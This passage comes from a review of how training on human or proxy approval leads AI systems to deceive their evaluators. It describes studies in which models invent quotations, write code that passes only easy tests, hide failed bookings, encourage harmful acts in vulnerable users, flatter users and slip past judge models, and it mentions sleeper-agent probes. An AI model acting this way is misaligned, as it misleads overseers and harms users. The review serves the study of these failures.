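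They do not require an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A model "covers" the true model if it can represent every combination of true return and feedback that the true model can. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a covering model gives the correct return function if it leaves no ambiguity. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the evaluator's real beliefs, but a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

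A small version of the robot-hand problem illustrates this trade-off. A hand and a button each occupy a square in a two-by-two grid, and pressing earns a reward only if they are in the same square. The evaluator looks from below, so she can tell left from right but not how far up the grid anything is. If the system allows any reward for pressing, it could add a point for pressing in one wrong position and subtract a point for pressing in the mirror-image position, which looks the same to her, and her feedback would not change. Lang and Forré remove the ambiguity by assuming that positions differing only by a rotation or reflection have the same reward. This assumption makes up for the evaluator's missing depth information, but the designers have to know that it is true.

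For realistic tasks, they suggest building the covering model from large pretrained models. They hope a linear translation could connect such a model's internal representations to human concepts, as sparse autoencoders appear to do by breaking a language model's internal activity into interpretable features. They call the proposal preliminary.

### An evaluator who knows the learner's policy

The evaluators in these examples may seem too naive. An evaluator who knew that a learner hides its failures would not treat a blank log as a success. In the installation example, she would rate every blank log −1, and the hiding policy's average rating would fall from 0.9 back to 0.

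Lang and colleagues prove that this reply is correct for an ideal evaluator. If she knows the learner's policy and how the environment works, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, then J_obs(π) = J(π). She may still misjudge individual runs, but her overestimates and underestimates cancel on average, so no policy can look better overall than it is.

They call these conditions unrealistic. The evaluator would need to know how often the learner fails and when it hides a failure, and with that knowledge she could calculate its average return without reading any logs. People who have only minutes to check an answer, like those in the next section's experiment, know far less. The policy also changes during training. An evaluator may correctly learn that the starting model's blank logs usually mean success, but this stops being true once training makes hidden failures common. A reward model fitted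 to her earlier choices will keep giving blank logs the same score until developers collect new comparisons and retrain it.

Some suspicion does not remove the incentive to hide failures when hiding itself carries no penalty. If the evaluator in the installation example took a blank log for a success only 5 percent of the time, her average rating for it would be −0.9, still better than the −1 for a visible failure.

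She could instead treat every blank log as a failure, which requires no knowledge of the policy. But this penalizes learners with a good reason to leave the log blank. In one version of the CUDA example, only one attempt in ten succeeds. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0, so the best choice is not to try. An evaluator who is 90 percent sure that a blank log hides a failure values that choice at −5.4. The learner gets a better rating by making a visible attempt, worth −3.5 on average, to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

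An evaluator who is shown more of what happened, as with the white lines, doesn't have to guess what silence means. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few ratings based on full observations, which are harder to get, with many easier ones based on partial observations. They also suggest letting the evaluator question the learner about what she could not see. That would help only if the answers were reliable, and a learner rewarded for what she believes has the same incentive to mislead her in its answers as in its logs.

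## An experiment in which training on approval misled evaluators

An evaluator can see all of a learner's output and still approve a wrong answer because she lacks the time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes this more common. They trained small language models on automatic stand-ins for human judgement, then paid people to check the models' answers under a time limit. After this training, people approved more of the models' answers, including many more of the wrong ones, although hardly any more of the answers were right. A later critique found faults in the training that cast doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

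### Correctness, human judgement and the proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. Correctness, R*, is what the developers want, such as the right answer to a question or a program that works. Establishing it usually takes skilled people with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. Human judgement, R_human, is the verdict one person reaches in a few minutes, including whatever shortcuts she takes. The training proxy, R_train, is the only reward the learner receives, and is an automatic score meant to predict human judgement, such as the output of a reward model.

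A learner can raise its proxy score without fooling anybody. The boat in CoastRunners scored well, but anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing. Wen and colleagues mention a summarizer that earned high scores for sharing words with reference summaries, although people could barely read what it wrote. Developers catch problems like these by reading a few outputs. They are much less likely to catch errors in the reward model's judgment that they also make themselves, because the text it wrongly scores highly fools them too, and they conclude that the learner has improved.

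Most earlier studies of misleading models had prompted or trained the models to mislead. Wen and colleagues wanted to see whether models would mislead without being prompted or trained to. They call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

### How the experiment worked

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The learner had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

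The learners were two models with seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Each first learned to imitate example solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They fitted a task-specific one to people's judgements of arguments about the reading questions, and a general one to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Programming had no large set of human judgements to learn from, so the learner received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

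To check the results, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering for the first task, and 10 students who knew Python for the second. They started with 45 and 20 but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The final evaluators were probably more careful than average. For 250 questions per dataset, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced each one, and nobody saw the same question twice.

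Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage beside it, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. A passage of 5,000 tokens is perhaps 3,700 words and would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the reading evaluators had to search for the relevant part or rely on the learner's argument.

### What changed after training

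The table gives the results for all three setups. The error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, calculated only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
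| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of them. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that cites the experiment to support its account of sudden changes in policy, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the general reading setup.

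If correctness did not change at all, these figures also show which outputs received the extra approvals. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the task-specific reading setup, the error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0, so out of every hundred outputs, evaluators must have approved about 11 more wrong ones and about 5 fewer right ones. Because they also rejected more right answers, greater generosity alone cannot explain the change.

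With two options per question, random guessing would be wrong half the time. Evaluators in that setup were wrong more often than that after the model was trained, although the scoring may explain part of this, because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection. Even before training, evaluators did not do much better than guessing, with an error rate above 40 percent in both reading setups. The trained models show what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because people rated them higher and overrated them more.

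Evaluators also reported how confident they were. After the model was trained, they accepted more of the wrong reading answers with 100 percent confidence and more of the wrong programs with 75 percent confidence. Wen and colleagues advise caution here because the payments discouraged evaluators from reporting doubt. For a program, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75 percent, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2. An evaluator trying to maximize her expected pay would therefore always have claimed certainty. If she thought her verdict had a 60 percent chance of being right, for example, she could expect $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming 75 percent confidence.

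### Why the wrong outputs were convincing

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense, while the trained model's looked more like real support. In one case the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with an invented quotation full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The model also picked out real sentences that seemed to favour the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

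The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, so evaluators could tell that something was wrong. Training removed many of these contradictions without making the answers more accurate. The remaining reasoning errors, such as a doubtful causal claim, were harder to spot.

In programming, evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on running tests. They typically wrote a handful of simple ones, and some wrong programs passed them all. The trained model had never seen these tests, but a program built to pass two easy tests will often pass a few similar ones. One program that passed all of its evaluator's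 tests passed only 26.8 percent of the tests in APPS. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its clearer layout let the evaluator find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues then checked whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the wrong programs. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its instructions. The probe scored 99.3 percent on that model, on a scale where guessing scores 50, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. This may be because the sleeper agent had learned when to write bad code, while the RLHF model had only learned to write code that passed two tests and may have had no internal sign that the rest would fail.

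### Was the programming reward too crude?

Wen and colleagues chose to reward the learner for passing two easy tests after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They later found that the reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators and actual correctness. The reward therefore predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did, and better than the program's actual correctness did. This weakens the objection that two easy tests are a poor substitute for human judgement and that a learner trained on them was bound to write bad programs.

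This is a good answer to the objection that the proxy did not resemble the evaluators. But a developer who has 34 tests for a problem has no reason to train on only two. The setup is a better model of work that has no thorough tests, where an evaluator has to improvise.

The data do not support lower effort as an explanation for the evaluators' extra mistakes. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both models. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more variety. The error rate rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71 percent with the task-specific reading reward, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent in programming. The programming result is the least statistically certain (p = 0.049) because it comes from only ten people.

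As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself and had evaluators judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than it had when the models were trained on the proxies. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain why the evaluators were misled.

The control is more informative for programming than for reading. In programming, the learner produced the same kind of output in both cases and only the number of tests changed. In reading, the control rewarded only the choice of answer, so it did not train the learner to argue well. Evaluators found the learner's explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure. The reading control does not show what would happen if a reward favoured both the right answer and a good argument for it.

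### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a more damaging criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). They examined the experiment's code and found that neither reward model received the passage when it scored the learner's reading answers. Each received only the question, the options and the learner's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

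The learner didn't have the full passage either, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and it judged the text insufficient in 86 to 88 percent of cases. When they reran the training, each resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. A learner that can't find the right answer can still earn more reward by defending a guess more persuasively, and one way to do that is to invent quotations.

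They then gave the learner and the general reward model the whole passage. The old learner could not take in texts that long, so they used a newer one, Llama-3.1-8B. They also changed the prompts so that the learner reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. With the original code, accuracy had fallen slightly while the proxy reward rose.

To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed most of the text again. Accuracy fell back to little better than chance, so the text mattered. But reward hacking, which they defined as a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information was "entirely" responsible for it, since the new model or prompts were enough to remove it even without the text. Their definition also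 excludes a model whose proxy reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, which is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This reply has some merit, since people often rate answers without reading the sources. But the paper does not mention the missing text, and the reply justifies withholding it from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the learner. A developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the passage from the system that had to produce them.

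The measurements of human judgement are still valid. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment, and its evaluators did have the passage. However, the evaluators were judging a learner that had mostly been unable to find the right answer and had trained on a reward that couldn't identify it. The reading results show that training under those conditions can make wrong answers more convincing to people, but they are a poor guide to how much this happens when developers supply the relevant information.

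The programming result is more credible, although the critics found problems with it too. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The critics did not rerun this task. The control trained on all the tests probably had the same limits, in which case the limits alone cannot explain the higher false positive rate.

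### Evaluators and models the experiment did not cover

Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators with different levels of skill or give anyone more time. With more time, evaluators would probably have caught many of the invented quotations by searching the passage for them, but it might have helped them less with a subtle flaw in an argument. The researchers also asked evaluators only whether each output was correct, and more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

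The form of the explanation may matter too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged AI answers, half of them wrong. When the explanation argued only for the answer, as the arguments in the reading task did, a very high share of the answers people approved were wrong. The share was lowest, at 40.9 percent, when the explanation gave points for and against. People in that group approved 57.3 percent of answers, so they still accepted about 47 percent of the wrong ones.

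It is also unclear how the effect changes with model size. A larger model can give more right answers, which leaves fewer errors to disguise, but it may also disguise them better. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) offers a little evidence on a related behaviour, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives an answer that doesn't work. Among six public models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, those trained on preferences did this slightly less than those trained only to imitate examples. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44), and six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

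### How persuasive current models are

Models have become much more capable since 2024, and recent ones can persuade people better than human experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

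The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, were instructed to persuade by providing information. Their human rivals competed for cash bonuses, and the debaters, who included four world champions, had also researched the issues in advance.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
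| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The 4.1 points in the last row are the AI's lead over the coached debaters in the same experiment. By the same measure, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

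The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as little and as slowly as the debaters did. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

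In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

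Changing someone's opinion is a different task from getting a wrong answer past a paid evaluator. Wen's evaluators were looking for errors, earned more when they were right, and had a passage to consult or a program to run. Hackenburg's participants were not asked to find errors. A person who comes to support a policy after hearing 37 claims about it has not necessarily made a mistake, and Hackenburg's experiment had no answer key that could show one, so it gives no false positive rate. It also does not show that training on approval made these models more persuasive, because the researchers told the AI to persuade and compared it with people rather than with the same model before training.

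How strongly participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. An evaluator who has no time to check each claim may judge accuracy no better, and she has less time for each when a learner makes 37 of them. Limiting the length of the learner's answers might help with arguments like those in the reading task. It would help less with code, because Wen's evaluators accepted wrong programs that were hard to follow and passed a few simple tests, and short programs can also have both features.

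## Systems trained on their users' approval

Wen and colleagues paid people to look for mistakes, but chatbot developers can also collect judgements from ordinary users, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This feedback costs the developer nothing and comes from the customers it wants to please. But a user who rates an answer has often just described her problems and opinions to the chatbot, and the reply may have changed how she sees them. A learner trained on her approval can therefore get higher ratings either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants.

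### Simulated users in four settings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on this kind of feedback, with other language models playing the users. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. The simulated users gave some of its conversations a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it on these ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only yes-or-no labels, not comparisons between two answers. They repeated the process with the updated model until its ratings stopped rising.

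The table describes the four settings and what the learner did after training.

| Setting | Simulated user | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes support for it | encourages her, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has returned an error | claims success, talks her out of the trip, or carries on as if nothing had happened |
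| Advice | is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | leaves out the risks, which makes her more likely to do it |
| Politics | asks a question that reveals her opinion | agrees strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

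Like the evaluator who sees only a log, the booking user can be kept from seeing a failure, so the learner gains by hiding it. The advice setting comes closest to changing the evaluator herself. A simulated user who takes the harmful action has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more highly, so the learner gains by influencing what she does. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

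### Singling out 2 percent of users

Not every user would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users reward sound advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. The minority's background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2 percent of users, the learner came to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even without being told that these users were gullible, as long as something in their descriptions set them apart.

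A hypothetical example shows why even a small group of vulnerable users is enough to reward a learner for targeting them. Suppose ordinary users approve of sound advice 90 percent of the time and of harmful encouragement 10 percent of the time, while vulnerable users approve of sound advice 20 percent of the time and of harmful encouragement 90 percent. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a learner that gives everyone sound advice wins approval 88.6 percent of the time, and one that encourages everyone wins it 11.6 percent of the time. A learner that encourages only the vulnerable users and gives everyone else sound advice wins it 90 percent of the time. A smaller vulnerable group would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it. To the developer, the 1.4-point rise in average approval looks like a modest improvement to the product.

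Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. As Williams and colleagues point out, a learner usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

### Safety data and model judges

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix examples of safe and unsafe answers from two public datasets into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. But those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour, because a model that misbehaves with only a few people will pass a test that includes no one like them. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, and it had no effect on them when only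 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version of it worked reliably. In the booking setting, the learner stopped lying about bookings, which the judge could recognize, and instead discouraged users from travelling, which the judge often missed. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognized most of the harmful answers, but the learner still became harmful by training on the borderline cases that remained in the data.

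Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy model to reason in writing before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. That justification may not be why the model gave the advice, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer.

The researchers wrote the users' willingness to reward harmful advice into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do the same, or whether a learner could identify them from their messages. The conversations were also short, with one or two replies from the learner, and training became unstable when the team tried up to ten. The experiment therefore tests how well a learner can find users who already reward bad answers, but hardly tests whether it can lead an ordinary user to start rewarding them over several weeks.

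### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added the ratings as a new signal, changed how memory was used and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

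The primary signal can lose influence without becoming less accurate if users' ratings make up a larger share of the reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20 percent of the reward, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.58. If they make up 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. The ranking switches at 40 percent.

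The updated model flattered users, but it also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's usual tests had mostly looked good before the launch, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of these users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

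OpenAI says that its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings had also become part of the training reward, so the A/B test was a weak check on that reward, because a model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well when users are asked whether they approve. Only the expert testers had a good chance of noticing a fault in judgment that users shared, but they had impressions to report, while the A/B tests produced numbers.

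The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

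OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B results are good, and to take testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to let some users opt in to trying models early, and to announce even small updates. These measures mostly strengthen the checks that do not depend on users' immediate approval, which is where the process had failed. But OpenAI's explanation is an early account from the company responsible, and it gives no figures for how much each change to the model contributed to the sycophancy, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may have been the main cause or only one of several.

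### How users rate conversations that could harm them

Anthropic also collects thumbs ratings, for its chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a team from Anthropic and two outside institutions studied 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users, which they defined as leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Claude models graded the conversations so that nobody had to read them. More than 95 percent of the grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

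Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Typically, a user proposed a belief, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on it, rather than Claude inventing a story. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

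Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment and in every subject area, so more generous ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones cannot fully explain the difference.

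Ratings differed more when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations were rated well below average when users had sent a message Claude wrote for them, for example to a former partner, and then said that they regretted it or that it did not sound like them. But conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief were rated above average. In the December sample, most of these users still expressed the belief and did not express regret, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Approval can therefore reward harm that users do not notice, although it gives some warning when they do.

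These are correlations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People also choose whether to rate, so the sample may not represent users in general.

A developer does not have to train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, however. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (best-of-n sampling). Picking from more answers did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but the reward model would not correct a learner that already gave such replies.

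### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

To find out whether sycophancy itself raises ratings, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either supported or criticized that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

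The table gives the estimated effect of receiving the sycophantic reply instead of the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7. The second experiment also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI system.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
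| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic source more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read a critical one. Believing that the reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on them.

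The ratings in the third row are close to the reward a learner trained on user approval would receive, so such training would favour the sycophantic reply. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants may have disliked being condemned at least as much as they liked being supported, so a chatbot that gently explained the other person's point of view might lose much less approval.

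The live chat also lacked a correct answer, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants were probably in the right, so a rise in confidence shows that the chatbot influenced them but not that it misled them. The imagined disputes are better evidence of error because Reddit users had already judged them, though their verdict is only majority opinion.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 and let the models give only a verdict, so newer models that can explain themselves may do better.

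### When the user's preferences change

In all this evidence, researchers could call a change harmful by appealing to a fact, a community verdict or the user's own regret. Sometimes a user simply comes to want something else. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP), a tuple

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

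S and A are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, which cover her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a will lead to state s′ and put the person in cognitive state θ′. The learner's actions can therefore change how she judges what it does next. Unlike a CRMDP, a DR-MDP contains several reward functions, and nothing in the model marks one of them as the true one.

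In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes them and values each showing at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each showing at +100. If the system stops, his original preferences return. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system shows him conspiracy theories three times. The total is −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his new ones. They call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by all the reward functions a person could come to have.

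Existing training methods tend to determine which of a user's preferences count without anyone having decided it. A recommender system that learns from clicks scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to judging by final preferences, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. By that standard, converting Bob is worthwhile even if he sees only one conspiracy theory.

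Using Bob's initial preferences as the standard protects him only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one, drawing him back in if he loses interest by chance. The same standard can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it and values each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

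Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a weakness in each of them. The table lists the other five.

| What the system should maximize | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Reward by the preferences the person would have developed without it | It cannot help her improve on those preferences, and may still push someone like Derek away from them |
| Reward by her preferences at each moment, without altering how they would have developed | It can often do nothing useful |
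| Reward by her present preferences, one step ahead only | It may still influence her for quick approval, and it cannot plan |
| Reward by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| An outcome at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences she could have | If her possible preferences conflict as Bob's do, it can only do nothing |

The first of these resembles the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues proposed for riggable learning, and the third resembles myopic training.

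Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either, because planning further ahead discourages some kinds of influence and encourages others. A system that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait headlines, which win clicks now but lose trust later. It will also convert Bob, which lowers reward by 100 at first and becomes worthwhile only from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person can change once and permanently. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes reward by her preferences at each moment will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI has promised to do, should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it would also reward any lasting change that made them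 easier to satisfy.

### Influence that people may welcome

One could object that this treats influence as harmful, when much of it is valuable. People go to teachers and therapists to change. A tutoring program that left its pupils' interests unchanged would be a poor one, and a therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences might encourage the unhealthy habits of thought the patient came to change. Carroll and colleagues accept this. They note that people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count, and they hope that AI systems can too.

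They also point out that the influence in Bob's case can look desirable when the same numbers describe a different situation. Suppose a boy values each violin lesson at −100, but would value it at +100 once he had learned to play. Many parents would pay for the lessons. Since the reward functions are the same as Bob's, the difference between the acceptable influence and the unacceptable one must lie in something the model leaves out, such as whether the person learned anything true or agreed to the process beforehand. The example is a good reason not to forbid all influence, but it doesn't give developers a reward to train on.

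A user's later approval cannot show whether an assistant changed her for the better, because a grateful pupil and a contented conspiracy theorist would both press thumbs up. If the change is in a factual belief, an outside evaluator could check it, for example by establishing that no intelligence agency is following the user. Changes in values are harder to check. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover her own values, and that an assistant which substitutes its judgement for hers may disempower her even if the aim is to help her. They do not object to deference as such, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give up authority, and they allow that users' ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer. For users in an acute crisis, such as those who talk of suicide, they think immediate safety should come before empowerment.

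## Systems that act on the scorer itself

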